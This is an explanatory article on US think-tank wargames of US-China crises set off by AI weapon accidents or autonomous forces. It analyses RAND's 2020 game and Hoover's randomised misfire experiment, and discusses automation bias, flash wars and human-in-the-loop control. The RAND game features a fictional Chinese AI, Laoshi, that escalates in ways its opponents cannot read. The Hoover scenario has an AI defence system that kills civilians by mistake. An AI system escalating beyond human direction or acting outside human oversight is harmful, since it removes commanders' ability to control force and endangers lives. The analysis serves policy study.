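# Think-tank wargames of US–China crises set off by AI accidents or AI-enabled weapons

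## What these wargames are and how an AI accident could start a crisis

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict and face consequences set by rules, a script or a referee. US research institutes have long used wargames to think about a war with China, and in some newer ones AI sets off the crisis. In one, a weapon that uses AI to pick its targets fires by mistake during a standoff over Taiwan, and players acting as advisers to the US president must recommend a response. Other games give both sides large autonomous forces, or leave players unsure whether an AI system or a foreign government caused an attack.

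Two of the organisers, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), are Washington think tanks. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, does much of its research for the US armed forces. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has a Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a smaller Californian group that works on security risks from new technology. The players in these organisations' games are mostly former officials, military officers and academics, and games about AI often also include people who build it.

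Few Chinese players take part in these games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover initiative, said in the Hoover Institution's 2023 podcast interview *Cyber-Rattling* that she had invited Chinese and Russian diplomats to her games, but none had yet accepted. Americans therefore usually play Beijing as well as Washington, and if they play Beijing the same way every time, the game tests an American plan against Americans' idea of China. Schneider described one exception, a Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts from rival countries who do not officially represent their governments) in which Americans and Chinese have worked through AI scenarios together.

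### How a tabletop exercise runs

Many of these games are tabletop exercises (TTXs), wargames in which players in assigned roles discuss how to respond to a scenario, usually within a day and without deploying real forces. A wargame is for situations in which nobody is sure what the plan should be, whereas NATO is rehearsing an existing plan when it flies 250 aircraft around Germany.

The day starts with a briefing in which the organisers, known as the white cell, set out the date, the crisis so far, the forces on each side and what the players are supposed to know about the weapons. Then they hand out roles. One player might be the secretary of defense and another the director of national intelligence, while a second team in another room plays the Chinese leadership. Smaller games have a single team, and the white cell plays everyone else.

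The first move follows. A move is one round of the game, in which the players learn what has happened, argue about it, and hand in their choices. They also ask for information the organisers may not have thought of, such as how many crew were on the ship or whether Beijing has said anything, and someone has to invent an answer that fits the rest of the story.

The white cell then works out what the choices lead to, which is called adjudication. It can use a rulebook with odds for each engagement, the judgement of experts in the room, or a script that gives every team the same second situation whatever it chose in the first. Rulebooks are less exact than they look, because, as Schneider points out, even designers with classified data are guessing when they estimate how whole networks of weapons would perform against each other in combat. A script makes groups easy to compare, but the players'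 choices no longer change anything. The NATO wargaming handbook lists decisions, friction and feedback as the three key elements of a wargame, and a fully scripted game has little feedback.

After the last move, the players explain their decisions in a debrief. The wargamers Panda and Reddie (2026) call this step "analytically essential" in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. A record that a team ordered a blockade is much less useful without the reason, which might be fear of looking weak, distrust of an intelligence report, or an admiral who dominated the discussion.

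### What one play can support, and what a hundred can

Some wargames are meant to teach, and others to answer a question. Those meant to answer a question can be exploratory or analytic. Designers run an exploratory game once or twice to find problems nobody had listed. They run an analytic game many times to test a hypothesis, randomly varying a detail of the scenario, called a treatment, between groups. For instance, half the groups might read that the rival navy has admitted a malfunction, and half that it has said nothing. If the first half retaliates less often, the admission is probably the cause.

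Suppose a group plays a crisis once and it ends in war. That shows that informed people can get from the opening situation to a war by steps that seemed sensible to them at the time, which may well be news to a planner. It shows next to nothing about how likely the war is. By the usual statistical yardstick, a 95 percent confidence interval, one war in one play is compatible with any underlying rate from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. Repetition narrows the range. Schneider's series on cyber vulnerabilities and nuclear weapons had 580 players in 110 plays, and if half of 110 plays end the same way, the margin of error is about nine percentage points in each direction. (The number that matters is 110 and not 580, because people at one table talk each other round.)

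Even a precise percentage describes only these players in this scenario. Schneider acknowledges that games do not predict, and that a leader like Vladimir Putin does not follow the normal pattern. If a game opens with an AI accident, the designer put it there, so the game can inform a government about how people respond after a weapon misfires, but not about how often weapons misfire.

Wargames are also used to persuade, which is a reason to read their results with some care. In April 2023 Representative Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on China, had members of Congress play out a war over Taiwan. Schneider admired this as a way to get busy politicians to care about a problem and fund it. She also warned, in the same Hoover Institution interview, that a designer can rig a game to produce any outcome, and that when the Air Force leaks a game that suggests it needs new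 bombers, nobody should treat it as credible evidence. Published assumptions and outside evidence both help. *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023) quotes Becca Wasser, the head of the CNAS Gaming Lab, on the need for "always pairing game results with additional research".

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

In 2004 the US Air Force's planning directorate sponsored a wargame that escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the controllers. Similar things had happened in other large games, so the Air Force commissioned a study of why. Later work on AI takes much of its vocabulary from the resulting report, RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Thresholds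 are subjective, and one side may not know where the other's are.

Accidental escalation happens when an accident or unplanned event makes a conflict grow. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act provokes a stronger response than the side taking it expected. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north through Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and two more years of war followed. Beijing had tried to signal its intentions, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel.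 For decades, historians had thought it was the advance towards the Yalu river, much further north on the Chinese border.

Threats don't prevent accidents or inadvertent escalation, because in neither case does anyone choose to escalate. The two need different remedies. Against accidents, Morgan and colleagues recommend reliable machines, trained operators and careful rules of engagement (the orders that say when and how forces may fire). To prevent inadvertent escalation, a government has to learn the other side's thresholds and explain its own. It may be reluctant to explain them, because admitting what would frighten it into war also reveals weakness.

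Johnson (2021) stresses in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that real crises mix the categories. After bombs fell on London by accident, the reply was deliberate. If an AI weapon fired by mistake, a series of choices would probably follow in the same way, made by people who may or may not believe the firing was an accident.

### Four routes from a machine to a crisis

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, covers the main ways military AI might start or worsen a crisis.

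The most discussed risk is speed. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning a point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct it. Stray shots and misjudged manoeuvres happen in every military operation, and at that speed one could escalate before anyone had time to step in. Armed forces might reluctantly accept this risk to keep up with competitors. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded machines that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A fight could also be hard to end, because an autonomous system with no radio link cannot receive an order to come home. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had been signed because word of it had not reached them.

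A machine-learning system that beats people in testing may fail badly when conditions change, a problem engineers call brittleness. These systems learn from examples, and there are few examples of the situations that matter most here, such as the first hour of a naval clash between nuclear powers. Human officers can also work from an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system could follow guidance that broad. Today's language models handle vague instructions far better, but part of the problem would remain even with more capable AI, because a commander who sends out an autonomous vehicle has to fix some of its responses ahead of time, for situations that nobody has foreseen. Fear of falling behind may also tempt a military to cut testing short.

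A third difficulty is that the country attacked may not know whether the attack was intended. If an autonomous US boat fires on a Chinese patrol ship, Beijing has to decide whether Washington meant it. Governments already face this problem with human crews, who sometimes exceed their orders. With an autonomous weapon, it is also possible that no human intended the attack, and a government that did intend it could claim that no one did. This uncertainty can arise even when the weapon does exactly what its programmers wanted.

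Automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a system too much, weakens the safeguard most people would think of first, which is to keep a human in the loop so that the system cannot fire until a person gives the final order. This helps only if the person actually judges whether the system is right. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites the Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, when crews trusted the system's identification of friend and foe too much. He also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

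Time pressure would make this worse. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton imagine an AI system that warns of Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and proposes several responses. The commanders approve one within minutes, without being able to check the warning, so it is hard to say what having a human in the loop adds.

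In a famous case of an operator distrusting a warning system, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new early-warning system reported five American missiles with the highest confidence. Petrov doubted the system and thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, so he correctly treated the alert as a malfunction. That system didn't use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm from an AI system after seeing it be right many times. He expects over-trust to be worst when a technology is new and users haven't yet learned its faults, and he expects them to go through a later period of trusting it too little.

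### The flash-war analogy

The usual example of the speed problem comes from Wall Street. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Europe, one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a US futures regulator. The contracts, called E-minis, track the S&P 500 share index. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) reports that the program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken about five hours. It adds that high-frequency trading firms, whose own programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought the contracts and immediately tried to resell them.

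They sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 pm, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the official investigation quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Around 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had widened sharply but quickly returned to normal, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

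In a "flash war", each side's automated systems would respond to the other's, and the exchange of fire would grow before anyone had decided to go to war. Defense One gives the example of two countries whose cyber defences strike back automatically, so that one attempted data theft sets off a widening series of attacks. Even if people noticed in time, whichever side switched off its systems first would be exposed to the other.

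Battlefields lack the safeguard that markets have against this, an exchange that belongs to neither buyer nor seller and can stop both. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want a treaty that builds a similar circuit breaker into every military AI system, triggered by a measure of how fast a conflict is growing. They concede that an aggressor might learn to stay just under the limit. It is also hard to see who would check, during a battle, that the enemy's weapons had really paused.

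The analogy holds only to the extent that machines on both sides may respond without human approval. In 2010 every trading firm involved had given its programs that freedom. Armed forces have granted it much less, although CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that air defences such as Aegis and Patriot have worked semi-autonomously for decades. Human involvement also did not only slow the 2010 crash, since investors who saw prices falling sold too and deepened it.

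### Could better information calm a crisis?

There is a reasonable case that AI would make accidental wars less likely. Horowitz, who sets out both sides, points out that software that detects a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think, which makes them less likely to act on a false alarm. AI that sifts intelligence could also give each government a more accurate idea of the other's strength, so that fewer of them start fights they are going to lose. People also make deadly mistakes when they are tired or frightened. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike anything that limits their choices in a crisis, so both have reasons not to hand over control carelessly.

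The historical record gives this side some support. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That seems right, and it makes what policymakers decide soon after a malfunction a more interesting question than the malfunction itself. A wargame can roughly reproduce those decisions.

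But the sensors and software that let Washington see a crisis clearly might also let it find China's mobile missile launchers and nuclear submarines. If Beijing feared losing those weapons, it would be under pressure to use them early. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well enough any time soon, because submarines are hard to follow and launchers are hard to strike before they move. Even if he is right, Beijing could still feel that pressure if it believed the tracking would work.

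Governments can also share information deliberately, through confidence-building measures (CBMs). These are voluntary steps, such as notification or agreed signals, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Unlike arms control, they do not restrict the weapons themselves. The idea took shape after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 and on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. CBMs fall into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting what forces may do or how ready they are.

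Such agreements do little against a state that means to escalate. India and China had several about their disputed border, and their troops still killed each other there in 2020, though mostly with fists and clubs because the agreements discouraged firearms. Morgan and colleagues at RAND also object that a country that works hard to avoid misunderstandings may show how much it fears a fight, and a bolder rival could exploit that.

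### Why the Taiwan Strait

Most of these games take place in or near the Taiwan Strait, partly because a war there is what American planners worry about most. The setting also suits games about AI because it is a theatre of ships and aircraft, where uncrewed systems (remotely piloted or autonomous ships, aircraft or submarines) are likely to meet a rival's forces, and because both countries have nuclear weapons. The two countries also disagree about whose water it is. Washington regards the strait as international, so after a collision Beijing would probably see an intrusion and Washington an attack on freedom of navigation, before either had examined what the machines did. The two militaries also communicate much less reliably than the American and Soviet militaries did.

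According to the 2024 CNAS report, the most dangerous feature is the reward for shooting first. When two navies have similar technology and training, the larger one nearly always wins, but missiles can make the smaller fleet the larger one within minutes. If eight ships face ten and sink four by firing first, they then face only six. China's navy relies on missiles perhaps more than any other major navy. The Chinese military also has a separate service, the Rocket Force, whose weapons would do far more damage to aircraft parked on a runway and ships at a pier than to forces that had already scattered. American commanders know this and have their own reasons to hit Chinese command posts early.

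The people responding to an accident in the strait would therefore believe that they could lose the war by waiting. The sensible response to a misfire is to hold fire and find out what happened, but a commander who thinks it might be the start of an attack would see waiting as sensible for perhaps only a few minutes.

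## RAND's open-ended wargame with autonomous forces

A crisis between militaries that use autonomous systems can also escalate without a weapon malfunctioning. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the United States, Japan and China went from a show of force to a missile battle with casualties on both sides. The players' choices, rather than a fixed script, determined what happened next. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

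### Two forces built in opposite ways

The game is set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power. The United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have large numbers of AI and autonomous systems.

China had left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi. But it had been slow to modernise its ships and submarines, so many of its people were still at sea in the line of fire. The United States and Japan had left most decisions to people and much of the dangerous work to machines, although at one point they set the missile defences on their warships to work without human approval.

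### From a blockade to a missile battle

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game in December 2020. The confrontation began when China declared it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack achieved little because China's carriers were not modern enough for the lost connection to matter much.

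Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. During the exercise, they switched their missile defences to full autonomy. China watched but took no other action.

China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines attack merchant ships without warning. It also used AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. The first ship sunk was an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

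The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then decided they had put up with enough and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy only other robots, and that nobody would care or even notice. The play had looked a little like that for several steps. Wong told RAND that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that".

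China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got past the defences and caused damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range, China declared victory, and the game stopped. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued, so the withdrawal might not have ended the fighting.

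### Was speed the cause?

One insight RAND draws from the game is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage.

Surprise is easier to find in the play than speed. The Sasakawa account does not link any step to speed. It attributes the escalation to the Americans being unable to tell what China's AI was trying to do, and to China finding it easy to attack uncrewed targets. China may well have thought that sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down drones carried little risk. If so, this was inadvertent escalation in the standard sense, but it did not depend on anyone reacting in milliseconds. The decision to sink the submarine looks more like people losing patience.

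Better evidence on speed comes from outside the game. RAND suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets. One such case is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause that loss. Patriot batteries also had a very hard task. In the first 30 days of the Iraq war, they might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Working communications might have prevented the shootdown, but the battery's equipment had not yet arrived. Because the mistake happened within one alliance, it doesn't show how an enemy would have responded.

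### Who decides, and who is in the line of fire

RAND's analysis around the game includes a framework that classifies each side by whether people or machines make most of the decisions and whether the forces in harm's way are mostly people or mostly machines.

RAND considers escalation less likely, and a miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines are the ones at risk. People can step in when events are going wrong, and losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. The worst arrangement is the reverse, with machines deciding and people at risk, because events can move too fast for people to intervene and any mistake may kill someone. In the game, the allies were close to the safer arrangement and China was close to the worst one.

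A second scheme sorts the systems by whether they physically move and how fast they must decide. Software that defends a network against cyberattack does not move and must act at machine speed, so it would be useless if a person had to approve each response. Planning and advisory software does not move either, but it usually leaves time for a human decision. Among systems that move, a device that shoots down rockets aimed at a tank must react immediately, whereas a loitering weapon, which circles while it searches for a target, can often wait for an operator. Faster systems are generally riskier, but there are exceptions. An air-defence system reacts only to what approaches it, so it is less likely to start a fight than its speed suggests, though it might shoot down an airliner by mistake.

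Missile defence was among the fastest systems in the wargame, and setting it to full autonomy did not provoke a reaction. The trouble began with an order to a destroyer, which moves slowly enough for people to discuss what it is doing. Keeping a human in the loop would have helped there only if that person understood the AI's reasons for the blockade and was willing to overrule it.

The sinking of the submarine also fits poorly with the framework. People made the allies' decisions, and the allies had so far lost only machines, so by RAND's reasoning they should have had the least cause to retaliate. Yet they were the first to kill people. In the framework's defense, it covers both sides at once, and the allies' response was deadly because China had put a crew where the allies might have put a machine. But a government doesn't choose its rival's forces, so it can choose the safer mix for itself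 and still end up in the more dangerous kind of crisis. A blockade also threatens a country that imports most of its fuel and food, whether or not anyone is aboard the ships that sink. Losing only machines seems to have delayed the allies' retaliation without removing their reasons for it.

Removing crews may therefore lead to more small attacks but fewer reprisals. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that a lower risk of casualties weakens the political barriers to launching an operation. But a government that has lost only equipment has less need to retaliate. The net effect could be a calmer region or a more violent one, depending on how often small attacks go wrong.

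### The price of keeping people in charge

According to the Sasakawa account, Washington and Tokyo's approach of keeping people in charge was less likely to escalate the conflict, but it left them reacting while China decided when to escalate. If that result is general, governments that keep people in charge will lose initiative and be tempted to give up that control.

This result may not generalize. The scenario cast China as the country trying to impose its will, and a country trying to change things usually moves first, whether people or machines command its submarines. The allies were also not entirely passive, since they opened with a cyberattack. Rerunning the game with human decision-makers on China's side and allies who relied on AI would help separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the role.

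Another RAND exercise from the same year gives a more concrete reason to expect a disadvantage from remote human control. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to a small ground battle between American and Russian forces. Players fought it once without the new systems and once with robotic combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some fully autonomous. The remotely operated vehicles had easily exploited weaknesses that autonomous and crewed vehicles did not share. This is presumably due in part to the rules allowing jamming, since a remotely operated vehicle depends on its radio link.

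RAND's framework considers it safer for a person to make the decisions while a machine is exposed to attack, and a remotely operated vehicle is the plainest example of that mix. If such vehicles are also the easiest to defeat, commanders will want to give the machines more authority. The players also sent their robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts, and often used them openly as bait. That is sensible once a battle has begun, but in a standoff like the one around the Senkakus, it would mean deliberately giving the other side a target.

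### Signals between people and machines

Players in the 2020 game put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve. In older theories of deterrence, a threat is easier to believe if the person making it can no longer back down. A commander who hands the decision to a machine gives up some of the ability to back down.

Sacks gives the example of a country that blockades a stretch of sea with uncrewed ships programmed to attack anything that comes within a set distance. Their power to deter an approaching fleet depends on whether they would reliably attack and whether the fleet's commanders know it. If both are true, each side understands what will trigger an attack, which Sacks considers the most stable case. If the weapons are unreliable but the warning is convincing, the defender is bluffing. If the weapons are reliable but the warning hasn't got through, the attacker has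 to guess and may sail into them. If neither is true, both sides are guessing.

It is hard to say which of these the allied exercise resembled. China's inaction could mean that the signal worked, but it could equally mean that the Chinese side saw missile defences as harmless unless it attacked, or that the signal made no impression. In practice, nobody can see a software setting from another ship, so the allies would have to announce it and Beijing would have to believe them.

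RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation, partly because these are subtle and depend on context. A ship that turns away may be offering a way out or moving to a better firing position. An officer would judge which from what the two governments had said that morning, how the same ship behaved last year, and perhaps a sense of what the other captain fears. Sacks adds that designers often build autonomous systems to decide quickly and exploit openings, so they may press on where a person would hesitate. Such a system could mistake a fleet's withdrawal to ease tensions for an opening to exploit.

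The argument is plausible, but it did not come from the game. RAND lists it among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights it credits to the wargame. Sacks goes further and writes that recent wargames have "demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well. RAND's game is poor support for that claim, because its clearest misreading was by people, who failed to understand what a machine was doing with a destroyer.

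The authors' broader point fits what happened in the game better. Deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people. It now also depends on people understanding machines, machines interpreting people, and machines on opposite sides interpreting each other. The claim that machines read signals badly is also weaker than it was in 2020. Today's language models can interpret a diplomatic statement in a way that no military software of that time could, but this helps little if the system that has to detect the signal is a drone with a camera and a list of targets.

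### Would allies feel abandoned?

The United States practices extended deterrence, which means it tries to deter attacks on allies such as Japan and South Korea as well as on itself. It does this partly by stationing Americans where an attacker would have to fight them. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who compared such forces to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break, and gives the example of the army brigade that Washington sent to West Berlin in 1961. Soviet troops could not have taken the city without fighting Americans, so an American response was close to certain. If drones replace the troops, an attacker can destroy them without killing anyone.

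The game produced two tentative findings. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. Both can be true because Beijing would be judging what Washington would do after losing some machines, while Tokyo might mainly care whether the forces defending it could still fight. The risk is that an ally feels safe behind forces that deter its enemy less than the crewed ones did.

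The finding about allies also depends the most on who the players were. The Japanese and South Korean governments answer to voters who may feel differently about American drones than about American sailors, and a player can only guess at that. The authors are more cautious in their own analysis, writing only that autonomous systems could affect Washington's ability to reassure its allies.

### Imaginary machines and real reactions

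Laoshi, China's AI in the game, was fictional, so its decision to blockade one port with one ship had to come from a person in the game or a rule that someone had written. The game therefore can't show that military AI will behave in baffling ways, because that behaviour was an input. But the American team's bewilderment and the shift in mood after the first deaths were real reactions, so they deserve the most weight.

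Judgements about combat also affect the outcome. The fleets withdrew after somebody decided how many Chinese missiles got through. If the defences had been luckier, the fleets might have stayed, and China would have had no victory to declare. Tarraf and colleagues partly addressed this by writing their assumptions into rules and engagement statistics, which critics can dispute one at a time. They still thought later games should represent the AI more realistically.

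Because RAND played the game only once, it is also impossible to tell which details mattered. Partly for this reason, a later project, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, ran its games as a randomised trial. RAND presented its study as exploratory and recommended more wargames, as well as checks on whether new weapons and new plans for using them are likely to escalate a conflict. The second recommendation is sound even if the play was unrepresentative, because one plausible route to war is enough reason to look for others before the weapons enter service.

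RAND later widened the question in *Disrupting Deterrence*, in which Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues examined how new technologies in general affect strategic deterrence. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette, is mostly about how AI would change the fighting. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. The third is directly relevant to the 2020 game, in which China's central AI was an obvious target. The first American cyberattack tried to cut a Chinese carrier off from that AI, and it made no difference only because the carrier was out of date. A more modern Chinese fleet might have lost much more in the attack, and Beijing might then have had a reason to escalate before any destroyer left for Japan.

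## The Hoover experiment in which an AI weapon fires by mistake

RAND ran its game once and let the players steer the crisis. The Hoover Institution's wargaming initiative instead wrote a crisis in advance and ran it with dozens of teams, varying a few details from team to team. In every run of the original version, an American AI weapon kills Chinese citizens by mistake, and the players have to advise the president on what to do next.

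*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams, with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, military service or government. The paper mainly compares them with language models playing the same game, so it describes the human play only briefly.

### A standoff around a damaged destroyer

In the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, the crisis starts in April 2026, when an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters the zone in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May, the United States promises Taiwan missiles, artillery and command systems, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. China responds in June with an exercise that looks like a rehearsal for an invasion. The United States then sends the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan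 and its escorts from Japan towards the Taiwan Strait, and a second carrier group leaves San Diego.

Chinese coast guard ships order the Americans to leave. Maritime militia boats, whose civilian crews Beijing uses to support its navy, manoeuvre dangerously close to the American warships. Chinese fighters fly overhead and repeatedly lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. The militia boats crowd a US destroyer that is trying to return to port with a mechanical fault. When a helicopter brings extra security staff to the destroyer, militia crews fire at it with light weapons. The shots cause no casualties or damage, and the American commander decides not to shoot back.

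By now the sailors are overloaded, and their commanders are struggling to interpret the rules of engagement. Crewed defences can't respond fast enough to the growing number of threats. The designers therefore give players a good reason to want automation before offering them any.

### The weapon and the seven orders

The carrier group has a new AI system that links the defences of all its ships. It distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to shoot first. It has passed its tests, but no one has used it in a crisis. It can run fully autonomously or with a human in the loop, and full autonomy improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent because the system can engage targets faster.

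The group's commander wants permission to use it, which only the president can give. The players act as the officials who advise the president. Most of the six roles are one step below the cabinet, such as deputy secretary of defense and deputy director of national intelligence, and one is the commander of US forces in the region. Teams averaged between four and five people, so some must have left a role unfilled or given one person two. They plan for the next seven days, mostly with forces already nearby.

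The president has ranked three priorities: protect the lives of American service members, minimise damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. This order favours the AI weapon, because a faster defence serves the first two priorities and the main argument against it is the risk of escalation, which ranks last.

Each team describes the outcome it wants and then chooses as many of seven orders as it likes. Lamparth and colleagues used the labels on the right in their analysis, but the players' form did not include them.

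| Order | Label in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon the commander thinks fit | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | De-escalatory |
| AI chooses the target and decides whether to fire | Aggressive |
| AI chooses the target, a person decides whether to fire | Aggressive |
| A person chooses the target and decides whether to fire | Aggressive |
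| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

### What the designers varied

The experiment had three treatments, and teams were randomly assigned a version of each. Two of the treatments, the system's accuracy and the crew's training, came in the first move. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in testing, and others read 95 to 99 percent. In the basic version of the training treatment, the whole crew had taken computer-based training but only some had hands-on experience. In the thorough version, the crew was well trained and the system had been tested in high-stress conditions very like those in the strait.

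In the second move, the president has turned the system on, whatever the team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to it opens fire on militia boats near the carrier group and causes significant casualties. Chinese social media users treat the dead fishermen as heroes and call on Beijing to punish the United States. America's allies stay silent, waiting for Washington's response. The organisers tell every team that the weapon did not perform as intended.

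The third treatment varies China's reaction. In the "status quo" version, Beijing denounces American recklessness and announces large exercises, but also calls for calm. US intelligence sees no new deployments, and the militia and coast guard boats have withdrawn from around the carrier group. In the "revisionist" version, Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take Taiwan. Beijing declares the seas around the island to be its internal waters and starts regulating all flights in and out.

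The teams then choose their responses from a longer list that includes diplomacy, economic incentives, sanctions, intelligence gathering, cyber operations, a call-up of civilian reserves, and an attack.

### What the teams did

Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. China's posture did.

Accuracy made surprisingly little difference, given that a system that misjudges 30 percent of threats is far more dangerous than one that misjudges 1 percent. Schneider, who designed the scenario, offered a possible explanation in an interview with the Hoover Institution after about 300 people had played. She said that players generally don't trust the AI and hedge when they adopt it. They want some human oversight even if it makes the defence less effective, but nobody wants a human working without any help from machines.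 If most teams insist on a human in the loop whatever the test results are, better results would have little effect on their decisions.

The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on the teams' orders, although it rules out a very large one. If the 48 teams split evenly, 24 read about the more accurate system and 24 about the less accurate one. If 12 teams in one group gave a certain order, about 19 in the other would have had to give it for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The same is true of training. In an earlier version of the paper, with 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues reported a "tendency of an effect" for accuracy that fell short of significance. They no longer reported it after more than doubling the number of teams, so it may have been chance.

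The effect of China's posture is easier to believe, but it is weak evidence about AI. The two versions differ in what Xi wants, what Beijing claims, and what its boats do. Teams that read the revisionist version are responding to an attempt to take control of Taiwan's sea and airspace, which would alarm American officials even if no weapon had misfired. Because several things change at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of a conciliatory statement from the effect of the boats leaving. That distinction would matter a great deal to a government in the first hours after an accident.

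### Why 0.94 is not the probability of war

Lamparth and colleagues also looked at whether teams behaved consistently. Teams that chose aggressive options in the first move did so again in the second with a probability of 0.94 (95 percent range 0.86 to 1.00), compared with 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78) for teams that began with de-escalatory options.

The label "aggressive" is broad, which makes these numbers sound more alarming. In the second move it covers 12 of the 14 options, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. In the first move, an order that a person must choose every target and approve every shot gets the same label as an order to let the AI do both.

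A team might tell the carrier group to hold fire unless fired upon and keep all targeting in human hands. After the misfire, it might open talks with Beijing and ask the intelligence agencies what China is planning. Most people would call that team careful, but the experiment would count it as choosing an "aggressive" option in both moves. Schneider has noticed that Americans in her games nearly always begin with intelligence, covert operations and perhaps a little cyber activity while they play for time, which she calls the "throat-clearing move". The experiment would count each of those steps as aggressive too.

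Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare people with language models, which is reasonable. It would be a mistake to quote the 0.94 as the share of experts who would escalate after an AI accident.

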